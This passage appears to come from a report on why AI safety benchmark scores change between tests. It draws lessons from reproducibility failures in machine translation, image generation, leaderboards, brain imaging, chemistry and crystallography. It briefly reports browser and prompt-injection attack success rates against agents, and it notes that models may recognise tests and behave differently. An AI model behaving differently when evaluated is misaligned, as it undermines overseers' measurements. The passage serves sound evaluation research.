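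Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points, up or down, from one generation to the next. Fan and colleagues estimated how much of this could be noise by simulating models whose true accuracy never changed. The simulated scores changed by an average of 2.2 points, so the observed average was 3.6 times as large. It stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when the researchers left out a benchmark or a model family, or counted unreadable answers as wrong.

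Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were for the worse. About half would be for the worse if the models had stayed the same and only chance moved their scores, so this share is weak evidence of a real decline. Six of the 19 were also smaller than the simulated average. The size of the changes is better evidence, and it varied a lot between families. The average change, calculated from the published scores, was 3.7 points for Mistral and 11.3 for Qwen. Across all four families, the net rise in scores was 2.3 points per generation.

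The largest swings may not reflect real changes in the models. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. The model may have become less truthful, or the scoring software may have misread its answers. The software reads the first or last option letter in a response of at most 64 tokens, so it can misread a new model that phrases its answers differently, as happened with Llama 4 in Gringras's study.

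Fan and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. Four of the five benchmarks are non-standard versions, and two of those use labels derived by simple rules. The models are small (at most 12 billion parameters) and ran in compressed form. The researchers did not keep the answers to individual questions, so nobody can compare generations question by question. They also did not vary the questions or the sample, so it is unknown how much another 200 questions would change the results.

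They conclude that a safety score belongs to one release of a model, and that testers should measure it again for the next. This is well supported for the models they tested. It also means that readers of system cards can't assume a surprising change between two cards comes from the test, since a change of 8 points in either direction between two generations may be real.

### Why developers change tests, and what outsiders can't see

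Anthropic often had good reasons to change its tests. By early 2026, its automated browser test recorded almost no successful attacks on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Professional attackers then succeeded against Opus 4.6 at least once in 80% of 148 browser environments, with the company's extra safeguards switched off. If Anthropic had kept only the old test, its next system cards would have continued to report attack success rates near zero for models with a serious weakness.

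The replacement's attacks had been designed for Opus 4.6, and when Anthropic tried them on Mythos Preview, they succeeded in only one of 148 environments. In June, Anthropic used a different set of 129 environments, and attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded at least once in 55% of them. The new set was probably harder to resist, since the rate for Sonnet 4.6, which appears in both cards, rose from 55% to 76%. Mythos Preview's low rate may also have understated its vulnerability. The roughly 80-fold difference between the two Mythos rates is therefore not a reliable measure of how much easier the line became to attack.

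Developers also change tests to cover new threats. A test of malicious coding should include requests to create ransomware, even if they make older models look worse. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic states that its long-conversation tests are "not intended as static benchmarks" and serve to compare models at a given time. The figures suit that purpose because each card usually reports results for several models tested together, but problems arise when someone puts figures from different cards on one chart.

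Anthropic keeps most of its prompts and grading rules private. Publishing them would help people who want to get around Claude's safeguards, and the prompts could end up in training data. As a result, outsiders can't run the February version of the tests on a model released in June. They also can't see how many test cases changed, or which model graded the responses and with what instructions.

Even Anthropic's comparisons of its own models sometimes omit a model after a test changes. When Anthropic revised its tests on tracking and surveillance in June, it left out Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it had withdrawn both models after a US export control order. It also didn't rerun Fable 5 after a small change to its test of political balance, so it dropped the model from that chart instead of mixing old and new results.

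## Earlier cases in machine learning

Years earlier, changes to tests had made scores hard to compare in translation, image generation, game playing and general knowledge. Unlike most of Anthropic's tests, those tests were public, so researchers could rerun them and measure the effect of each change. Enough time has also passed to see which remedies people kept using.

### Word splitting in machine translation

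BLEU, introduced in 2002, became the standard measure of machine translation. It compares a system's output with a human translation by counting how many of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also appear in the human version. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for output that is shorter than the human translation, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. The formula does not define what counts as a word. Suppose the human translation is "the editor saves each rich-text file" and the system writes "the program saves each rich-text file".

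| | "rich-text" as one word | "rich" and "text" as two words |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 5 of 6 | 6 of 7 |
| Matching runs of two | 3 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Matching runs of three | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Matching runs of four | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| BLEU | 53.7 | 64.3 |

Splitting the hyphenated word gives the system one more correct word and longer runs of correct words, so the same translation gains almost 11 points. The effect is much smaller over a whole test set, where most sentences have no such word. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) measured the effect by preparing one system's translations for scoring in several common ways, for 12 language pairs. The scores differed by 0.5 to 1.8 points, which was more than many papers claimed as an improvement. From German to English, the system scored 31.2 with a popular word-splitting tool and 33.0 with the official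 script of the field's annual conference.

Other choices affected scores more. Adding a second human translation to compare against raised one English–Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. Researchers also often replaced rare words with a placeholder before training a system, and mistakenly doing the same to the human translation raised the English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post had once made a similar mistake, which changed scores by half a point. Many researchers also didn't know that a popular English–German test set from 2014 existed in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and the other with 3,004. Post couldn't work out exactly which settings the researchers had used in four of seven influential papers, including the one that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models).

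Post's remedy was a free program, SacreBLEU. It downloads the human translations and splits the text into words itself, so users never handle those translations. It then prints a signature, a short line of abbreviated settings that gives the test set, the number of human translations, the word-splitting rule, whether capital letters counted and the version of the program. For example, `tok.13a` stands for the conference's word-splitting rule.

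A standard rule can still be wrong for unusual text. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, which are written labels for signs and often contain asterisks. SacreBLEU's default rule splits off each asterisk and counts it as a word, so the asterisks in the output match those in the correct answer. One sentence scored 25.61 under the default rule and 10.18 without the splitting. The two scores would have different SacreBLEU signatures, so a reader could at least find the cause.

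### Resized and compressed images

Researchers who build image generators often compare them by Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its contents, and FID measures how far apart these numbers are for real and generated images:

FID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½)

Here μ is the average list for the real images and Σ is the matrix describing how the numbers vary together. The symbols with hats are the same quantities for the generated images, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower score is better, and two identical sets score zero.

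The network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the software has to shrink larger ones first. Good software averages over a wider area of pixels the more it shrinks the image. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that two widely used FID programs kept this area fixed, which left jagged edges and speckles. When they shrank the same real photographs of faces with a good method and with either program's method, the FID between the two sets was about 4.3 instead of zero. StyleGAN2, a powerful generator, scored 2.98 against real photographs, so changing the resizing method affected FID more than replacing real faces with generated ones.

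Most of the error cancels if both sets go through the same software. StyleGAN2's score then stayed between 2.68 and 2.99, whichever method Parmar and colleagues used. It jumped to 7.45 when they shrank the real photographs well and the generated ones badly, which can happen when a team downloads stored numbers for the real images and processes only its own. (Researchers who kept Perspective's 2020 toxicity labels while scoring new text with a later version had made the same kind of mixture.)

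Compression could even improve a score. A StyleGAN2 model that generates images of churches was trained on photographs saved as JPEGs, a format that discards fine detail. Saving the model's output as lightly compressed JPEGs lowered its FID from 4.00 to 3.48, with no change to the generator. Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, a program that resizes every image in the same way and includes reference statistics, computed with the same method, for common sets of real images.

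### Three programs for one exam

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked openly available language models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that gave the exam, all with the same questions but with slightly different prompts:

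- The original program, from the exam's creators, checks which of the letters A to D the model considers most probable.
- Stanford's HELM takes the model's most probable next piece of text, so a model can also fail by producing something other than a letter.
- EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each made up of a letter and its text.

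| | Original | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon ranked third of these four models with the first two programs and first with the harness. The harness lowered the stronger models' scores but raised that of GPT-NeoX, which had done little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Adding 15 points to every harness score would have corrected LLaMA 65B's score but put GPT-NeoX's even further off, at 48%.

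Volunteers then rewrote the harness's version of the exam to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. This resolved the discrepancy only for that leaderboard. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts. To address this, Stanford ran the exam itself and published every prompt and prediction.

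### What it took to keep one leaderboard comparable

Rerunning everything was not always practical. Hugging Face had added DROP, a test in which models read a passage and then count or sort things in it, to its leaderboard, and most models scored below 10 out of 100. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post on the problem, explains that the scoring software treated a full stop as the end of an answer, so "12.25" became "12". The software also failed to recognise a correct number if a line break followed it. Both faults came from the benchmark's official code.

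A proper correction would have required rerunning more than half of the questions. The leaderboard's last full update had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's tests because models had reached human level on some of them and had probably trained on others. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* also describes a new way of averaging, in which random guessing scores zero on every test. In one of its examples, model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the plain average, 26 to 25. After rescaling, with anything below chance counted as zero, B leads 5 to 2 with the same answers.

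According to the same post, Hugging Face kept using one version of EleutherAI's harness so that the leaderboard's scores would be comparable with each other. But the harness continued to change, and people who used a newer version got results that no longer matched the leaderboard's.

The new maths test turned out to have a bad grader, which could read an answer only after a set phrase and didn't accept 0.333333 as equal to 1/3. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company installed a better grader with three lines of code and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted since June. Scores on the maths test rose by 4.66 points on average. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because these models usually put their final answers in a box that the old grader couldn't read. The top four places on the overall leaderboard stayed the same, but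 many models further down rose by 200 places or more.

### Memorised moves in Atari games

Studies of game playing differed in more than their scoring code. For years, researchers who train programs by trial and error measured progress on dozens of Atari games, using a shared platform called the Arcade Learning Environment. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that papers followed different rules on the same games. Some trained each program for a fixed number of video frames. Others used a fixed number of games, which gives better players more practice because their games often last longer. Some papers reported the best version of a program from any point in training, and others reported the final version. In *Centipede*, one learning method reached a high score early and then got much worse, so it would look much better under the first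 reporting rule than under the second.

A standard training run equalled about 38 days of play at normal speed. Because retesting rival programs took so much computation, researchers often compared their own results with published scores obtained under different rules.

The games were also predictable, since the same joystick moves always led to the same result. To show how far a program could exploit this, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, which repeats the best sequence of moves it has found and occasionally tries a change. They then added "sticky actions", a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the player's previous move instead of making the new one. The table gives average scores in two of the five games they tried. DQN is a well-known program based on a neural network, and Sarsa(λ) is an older learning method.

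| | *Asterix*, predictable | *Asterix*, sticky | *Space Invaders*, predictable | *Space Invaders*, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Brute | 6,909 | 308 | 1,432 | 148 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 4,173 | 3,411 | 723 | 583 |
| DQN | 3,501 | 3,123 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute went from first to last in both games. Some researchers had already tried to discourage memorising by making the player wait a random time before acting, but programs like the Brute still did well under that rule.

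Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That seems a little generous to Sarsa(λ), which also lost nearly a fifth of its score in these two games. Sarsa(λ)'s old scores would be a poor baseline for a new program tested with sticky actions.

The researchers built sticky actions into a new version of the platform, recommended one set of rules, and reran DQN and Sarsa(λ) on 60 games. They published scores from four points in training, the earliest after a twentieth of the full run, so that teams with little computing power could also compare their results fairly.

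### A second ImageNet test

ImageNet tests whether a program can identify the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories. By 2019, researchers had been tuning programs on the same test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that the high scores partly reflected familiarity with those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and had online workers check the labels, then ran old and new programs on the second test.

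Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The accuracy of AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% on the old test to 44.0% on the new one, and the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best model led AlexNet by 26 points on the old test and 28 on the new one, so the progress between them was real. Comparing scores across the two tests would have hidden some of that progress, because ResNet-152, a weaker model, had scored 78.3% on the old test, 6 points above the best model's score on the new one.

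Later models gained slightly more on the new test than on the old one. This is good evidence that researchers had not merely fitted their models to the old images, because in that case the gains on the new test should have been smaller. Recht and colleagues suggested that accuracy was lower on the new test because its images were a little harder. They had recorded what share of the workers accepted each image as an example of its label, and chose images so that these shares matched the original test's. When they chose only the images that workers accepted most often, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test instead of 12 points lower, though all the images were correctly labelled in both cases.

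Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then questioned the matching in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the shares were rough estimates. The paper explains the problem with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and one fair. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads every time and have the same record as the rigged ones. Similarly, some of the new photographs had high shares by luck, because they came from an unfiltered pool with many poor examples, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs.

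Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new ones had scored 2 points higher in the first measurement. After correcting for this, they attributed about 8 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy to the selection of images, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained. The slope of the line also fell to 1.01 ± 0.09. Later models may therefore have gained no more on the new test than on the old one, but there is still no sign that they gained less.

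Researchers have since proposed other causes. Many photographs show more than one object, and a model can lose a point by naming one other than the labeled object. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) tested 315 models and found drops of 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring, but 0 to 11 when any valid label counted. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) suggests age as a cause, since some of the new photographs date from 2012 to 2014 and all the originals are older. The effects of these causes can't simply be added up, because a photograph with two objects may also be one that fewer workers accept. Readers can still compare the models without knowing the cause, because Recht and colleagues ran all of them on both tests.

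### Which fixes lasted

Shared scoring programs have the longest record. Post took the idea from researchers who study sentence structure, who had used a common program called evalb to compare results safely for almost thirty years. *TensorBLEU* (2025) still calls SacreBLEU the gold standard for published scores. SacreBLEU probably lasted partly because using it was less work than preparing the text by hand, and because anyone with a system's saved translations could easily score them again. However, everyone who uses a shared program also shares its mistakes, as happened with DROP.

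The signature that SacreBLEU prints is useful only if people copy it into their papers. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a survey of 769 papers, warns that a paper's use of SacreBLEU doesn't mean that it gave the signature or compared its scores correctly. Some papers copied older scores from other papers.

A signature can also fail to record the setting that changed. In *Did you change the way you run evals today?* (2023), a team reported that the Open LLM Leaderboard had tested the team's model twice in one day with the same recorded configuration, and that the second score was much lower. Current version schemes for agents have to record far more settings than those for a translation score.

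Central re-running helped readers most, because they could compare thousands of models without checking any settings. It was also the most fragile fix, because it depended on one organisation continuing to pay for the computing. Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which it now lists among its archived projects.

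## Reproducibility failures in other computational sciences

Once an organisation stops running a leaderboard, nobody can test old and new models on it under the same conditions. Brain-imaging researchers, by contrast, can measure a saved scan again years later with old or new software, and any difference between the results can't come from the person's brain. Brain imaging, chemistry and physics therefore show how much software alone can change a result, and how long an error can go unnoticed.

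### Brain scans measured with different software

FreeSurfer is a free program that outlines the parts of the brain in a scan and calculates their volumes and the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Its developers advised users not to change versions or computers partway through a study, but users kept asking about this, and nobody had systematically measured the effect of such changes. Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012) measured it in *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, using 30 scans from a continuing study of psychosis and about 300 days of computing time.

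Processing a scan twice on the same setup gave identical results, but the results changed when the setup changed. The table gives average differences regardless of direction. The first two rows come from Macintosh computers, and the last two from FreeSurfer 4.5.0.

| What changed | Difference in volume | Difference in thickness | Volumes that changed significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSurfer 4.3.1 to 4.5.0 | 3.05% | 1.06% | None of 182 |
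| FreeSurfer 4.5.0 to 5.0.0 | 8.76% | 2.80% | 94 of 178 |
| Macintosh to Hewlett-Packard | 4.27% | 1.56% | None of 182 |
| Mac OS X 10.5 to 10.6 | 4.10% | 1.58% | None of 182 |

Changing the computer raised some volumes and lowered others, and the differences averaged almost zero. This adds noise, which a larger study can reduce. Version 5.0.0 shifted about half of the volumes consistently across the 30 people, and scanning more people would not remove that error.

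In most parts of the brain, Alzheimer's disease causes changes about ten times as large as the largest of these differences. But in the left parahippocampal gyrus, a region whose shrinkage researchers had proposed as an early sign of the disease, measurements differed by 14% between patients and healthy people and by 13% between FreeSurfer versions. A study that upgraded FreeSurfer between a patient's first and second scans could have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for an effect of the disease.

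Gronenschild and colleagues could not tell which version was more accurate, because they had no hand-drawn outlines to compare the results with. They advise anyone who upgrades during a study to reprocess all the earlier scans, which is the same remedy as backfill. Some upgrades do not affect the results, such as the one from Mac OS X 10.6.4 to 10.6.5.

### How a difference in the last digit grows

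An operating system can affect a brain measurement because many programs use the system's library to compute basic functions such as sines and exponentials. Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, ran identical brain-imaging software on two Linux systems, one with a library from 2006 and the other with one from 2013. They recorded the programs' calls to the library and looked for places where the same input gave different outputs.

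One such input was 0.042260922. Both libraries gave its sine as about 0.04225, but the answers differed by roughly 4 billionths, the smallest difference the number format can represent at that size.

A difference this small can grow when a program rounds. Suppose a program rounds a result down to a whole number and repeats a step that many times. If one library leads to 7.0000001 and the other to 6.9999999, the program repeats the step seven times on one system and six on the other. The two runs then work with different data. Glatard and colleagues think something like this happened in a program that outlines structures deep in the brain. In the scan they traced, the two systems gave the same results for 43 million calls. Then they gave different values for a cosine, the rounding functions soon gave different results, and within another million calls the two runs were calling different functions.

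The effect depended on the analysis. Removing the skull from the image gave identical results on both systems, and sorting the cortex into tissue types gave nearly identical ones. For the deep structures, only 286 of 2,250 outlines matched exactly. The usual measure of overlap between two outlines A and B is the Dice coefficient:

D = 2 × (volume shared by A and B) / (volume of A + volume of B)

Most outlines had a coefficient near 0.99, but the lowest was 0.59. If the two outlines with the lowest coefficient were equally large, they shared only 59% of their volume. In an analysis of brain activity, results differed for 12 of 37 people. Tiny differences in the correction for head movement caused all of these discrepancies.

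Summary statistics can hide differences between individual results. *A very simple, re-executable neuroimaging publication* repeated one analysis on different operating systems and found correlations of 0.918 to 1.000 between the results, although the volumes of individual brain structures could differ considerably. Researchers can avoid these differences by running the software in the same packaged environment, but Glatard and colleagues call this a workaround because the analysis remains just as sensitive to small changes. They recommend storing numbers more precisely in the parts of a program where small differences grow.

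### Chemistry scripts that paired the wrong files

In chemistry, results depended on the operating system for a much simpler reason. Chemists often identify a molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which produces signals at positions called chemical shifts. They compare the measured shifts with those calculated for each candidate structure. Philip Williams's team at the University of Hawai'i was doing this for compounds from cyanobacteria when it tried to replicate some calculated shifts. ChemistryViews reports that the same procedure gave different answers on different operating systems.

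The team, whose paper has Jayanti Bhandari Neupane as its first author, traced the problem to the Willoughby–Hoye scripts, published in 2014. A flexible molecule can take several shapes, and the scripts average the shifts over all of them. Each shape has two files, one with its energy and one with its NMR data. Shapes with lower energy are more common, so the script gives shape i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/RT) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/RT)

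Here E is the shape's energy above the lowest one, and RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Shape | Energy (kcal/mol) | Weight | Its own shift (ppm) | Shift the script pairs with it (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 82.1% | 70 | 75 |
| 2 | 1 | 15.1% | 72 | 70 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 75 | 72 |
| Weighted average | | | 70.4 | 74.2 |

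The error arises in four steps:

1. The script asks the operating system for the names of all the files and separates them into a list of energy files and a list of NMR files.
2. It pairs the first file in one list with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on, without checking that they belong to the same shape.
3. Suppose the system supplies the energy files in the order 1, 2, 3 and the NMR files in the order 3, 1, 2. The script then gives shape 1's weight of 82% to shape 3's shift.
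4. It reports an average of 74.2 ppm instead of 70.4 and gives no warning.

The pairs are correct on a system that lists files in order of name. They are also correct if both lists happen to be in the same jumbled order, so the same computer could give a correct answer for one molecule and a wrong one for the next. Williams's team tested four systems and got wrong results on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and on one of two versions of macOS.

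The error in the team's own shifts was less than 1 ppm, according to Chemistry World, but it could be larger for other molecules. More than 150 publications had cited the scripts by then, though not all of them had used the code. Chemists seldom state their operating system, so readers can't easily tell which results are wrong.

The corrected copy of Willoughby's *nmr-data_compilation.py* (2013) adds one line that sorts the file names and a check that stops the program if the shape numbers in the two lists don't match. Sorting fixes the known fault, and the check also catches a missing file. RRID's software registry entry, *Willoughby–Hoye Python Scripts A-D*, now includes a warning about the bug.

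### The sign error behind five retractions

A program used by Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute made the same mistake every time it ran. Comparing results from two computers exposed the faults in FreeSurfer and the chemistry scripts, but it would not have exposed this one. Between 2001 and 2005, the group published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial proteins that transport substances, including drugs, across the cell membrane.

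Researchers can work out a protein's structure from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. The scattered rays form a pattern of spots that come in pairs, and if the crystal contains suitable heavy atoms, the two spots in a pair differ slightly in strength:

Δ = |F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|

Here F describes the scattered wave behind a spot, and h, k and l give the spot's place in the pattern. The sign of Δ helps distinguish a structure from its mirror image. Chang's group used a program, not part of any standard package, that swapped the two spots in each pair and so reversed every sign. The group then fitted an ordinary protein model to a mirror-image map.

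In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) tested whether the usual checks could have caught the sign error. Jeffrey took data from two correctly solved proteins, deliberately reversed the signs and ran standard software. The quality statistics barely changed, because they depend on the size of Δ and not on its sign. With detailed data, a researcher would probably have noticed that the spirals in the protein turned the wrong way, but the first MsbA study had a resolution of only 4.5 ångströms, which makes the direction very hard to see.

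The first MsbA model had a high free R factor, which was a warning sign. This measure compares a model's predictions with data held back from the fitting, and a high value means a poor fit. The group attributed the high value to disorder in the crystal and then fitted 16 copies of the model at once. The free R factor fell by 7 percentage points, but the gap between the fit to the held-back data and the fit to the other data grew from 7 to 11 points, a sign of overfitting. The group also left out weak measurements, which improves the statistic without improving the model. Jeffrey concludes that getting the free R factor into a publishable range seems to have mattered more than checking how well the model fitted the map.

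Other researchers had doubts from the beginning. Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, quotes Christopher Higgins, who studied similar proteins and "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Korkhov and Tate (2009), in *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*, point out that Chang's EmrE structures were completely different from one that another group had obtained in 2003 with a different method, electron microscopy. The error came to light only after September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published a detailed structure of a protein related to MsbA. That December, Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006), in *Retraction*, withdrew three of the five papers, and the other two retractions followed. Other publications had cited the five papers 729 times.

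The wrong structures also made correct results harder to publish. *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions*, a 2007 blog post, quotes a news report in which the biochemist David Clarke says his team had trouble persuading journals to accept findings that contradicted Chang's.

Like repeating Chang's analysis with Chang's program, backfill can't reveal a fault that affects both scores. Every rerun of the prompt injection benchmark that Shaw audited would have counted the missing attacks as resisted.

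### Seventy teams with the same data

Researchers can also get different results from correct software, because they have to decide how to use it. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues set out to measure this in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020). They gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses the teams' results, each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was significantly active and submitted a map of the statistics behind each answer.

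No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on each question. Teams with very similar maps sometimes gave different answers, partly because the answer depended on each team's significance threshold and definition of the region. Similarly, two evaluators with nearly identical evidence can disagree about whether a safety threshold has been met if they count borderline cases differently.

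One response is to run many reasonable analyses and publish them all. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) publishes 24 typical analyses of scans from 1,080 people so that others can study which choices matter. METR did this on a small scale when it recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon with failures on short tasks counted as successes.

### Archived code that no longer runs

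Old results can be reanalysed only while the code still works. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) tested whether 9,078 files from Harvard's public research archive would still run. The files were written in R, a statistics language, and came from 2,109 packages of data and code, most of them in social science. An automatic system tried to run each file in three versions of R, allowing one hour per file and five hours per package. It also tried a cleaned copy of each file, after removing references to folders on the original author's computer and adding commands to install missing software.

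| | As deposited | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ran successfully | 952 | 1,472 |
| Stopped with an error | 2,878 | 2,223 |
| Ran out of time | 3,829 | 3,719 |
| Success rate without time-outs | 25% | 40% |
| Success rate with time-outs as failures | 12% | 20% |

Trisovic and colleagues exclude files that timed out from their success rates, since some might have finished eventually. But half of the files timed out, so the true success rate for the deposited files could be from 12% to 62%. The paper also gives a rate of 56% when the better of two attempts is counted for each file. This added only 109 successes to those from cleaning alone, and the rate rose mostly because far more files counted as time-outs and dropped out of the calculation. An attack success rate can change in the same way if a tester starts leaving out runs in which the agent never reached the attack.

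Trisovic and colleagues found no clear difference in how often old and recent code failed, and some files had probably never worked on any computer but the author's. Changes in software still mattered, because R installs the newest version of an add-on package by default, and that version may not work with older code. The oldest version of R in the test did best on code from 2016 and 2017.

A file that runs may still not reproduce the published result. The researchers looked closely at three packages in which every file had run. In one, two of the three output logs were almost identical to the originals, but the third differed in some decimal digits. Journals with the strictest rules on sharing data and code had the highest success rates, which suggests that checking code before publication helps, though authors who submit to those journals may also be more careful.

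### Fifteen physics programs that mostly agreed

Independent programs can also give consistent results. Density functional theory is a method for calculating the properties of molecules and materials from quantum mechanics, and many research groups have written their own software for it. Each program carries out the method differently, so physicists wondered whether the programs could reproduce each other's predictions. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) compared how 15 programs calculated the change in a crystal's energy with its volume, using crystals of 71 elements. The comparison also covered 40 variants of the data and approximations used to represent the atoms.

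Lejaeghere and colleagues conclude that recent programs and methods agreed very well, with differences about as small as those between high-precision experiments. Older methods agreed less closely. Agreement doesn't prove that the predictions match nature, because all the programs used the same basic approximation. But an error like Chang's, confined to one group's software, would probably have stood out from the other results.

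The closest example in AI testing is the joint exercise by three government institutes using a maths benchmark. The physicists had two advantages: their programs calculated a precisely defined quantity, and their comparison produced reference results that developers can use to check new programs.

### How far the comparison with AI tests holds

Each of these mechanisms has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

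| Mechanism | Case in another science | Counterpart in AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| New software version | FreeSurfer 5.0.0 | Perspective's lower toxicity scores for old texts |
| Different computer | Mathematics libraries | Memory limits on Terminal-Bench |
| Hidden mismatch | Wrongly paired NMR files | Liu's re-scoring command, which rebuilt the wrong environment |
| Undetected code error | Chang's reversed signs | Attacks that never reached the agent |
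| Analyst's choices | Seventy teams | METR's treatment of short tasks |
| Decay | Archived R files | Websites that changed under OSWorld |

The remedies are harder to apply to AI safety benchmarks. Gronenschild and colleagues needed only saved scans to measure the effect of a new FreeSurfer version. Testers can likewise regrade saved transcripts when a grader changes, but when the tasks or the harness change, they need to rerun the old model, which its developer may have withdrawn. Outsiders can't keep a copy of a model that they reach only through a company's service, the way a researcher can keep an old version of FreeSurfer for decades. Without the old model, testers have to link the scores statistically, as educational testing organisations do when their exams change.

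FreeSurfer produced the same results every time on the same setup, so any difference after an upgrade came from the upgrade. Changes in benchmark scores are harder to attribute when the grader is itself a model, because it may grade the same transcript differently from one run to the next, and even an unchanged grader can be more accurate on one model's outputs than on another's.

AI systems also vary from run to run, so testers have to repeat a test under the old conditions before they can attribute a difference to the new ones. In one analysis that started from random numbers, Glatard and colleagues found that repeating it on a single computer changed the results about as much as moving it to another operating system.

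Chang's error also had a definite correction, because other methods can reveal a protein's structure. There is no equally independent way to measure an agent's safety. People can label its actions, but their labels depend on a policy about what counts as harm, and that policy may change. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, or have trained on the test's contents, and neither problem arises with a scan.

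Unlike crystallographers, AI testers can easily build a test subject whose correct score they know. Jeffrey had to deliberately damage data from solved proteins, but a benchmark's maintainers can write a simple program that carries out every planted instruction it receives, and check that it scores close to 100% on the attack test. On the benchmark that Shaw audited, only 4 of 43 attacks reached the agent, so such a program could have scored at most 9%, which would have exposed the fault before anyone tested a real model.

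## How a trend can be kept when the test must change

In 1987, results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that has tested samples of pupils since 1969, appeared to show that American children had suddenly become much worse at reading. Between 1984 and 1986, reading scores had fallen steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds but not among 13-year-olds, and results in other subjects looked normal. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that test publishers and state officials had seen no such fall in their own tests. NAEP delayed its trend report while experts looked for an explanation.

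Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the decline in reading scores. The test had also changed in several ways, but they couldn't estimate the effect of those changes from their data. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that an expert panel noted the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and asked more background questions. One panel member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She thought the decline was real and blamed changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics.

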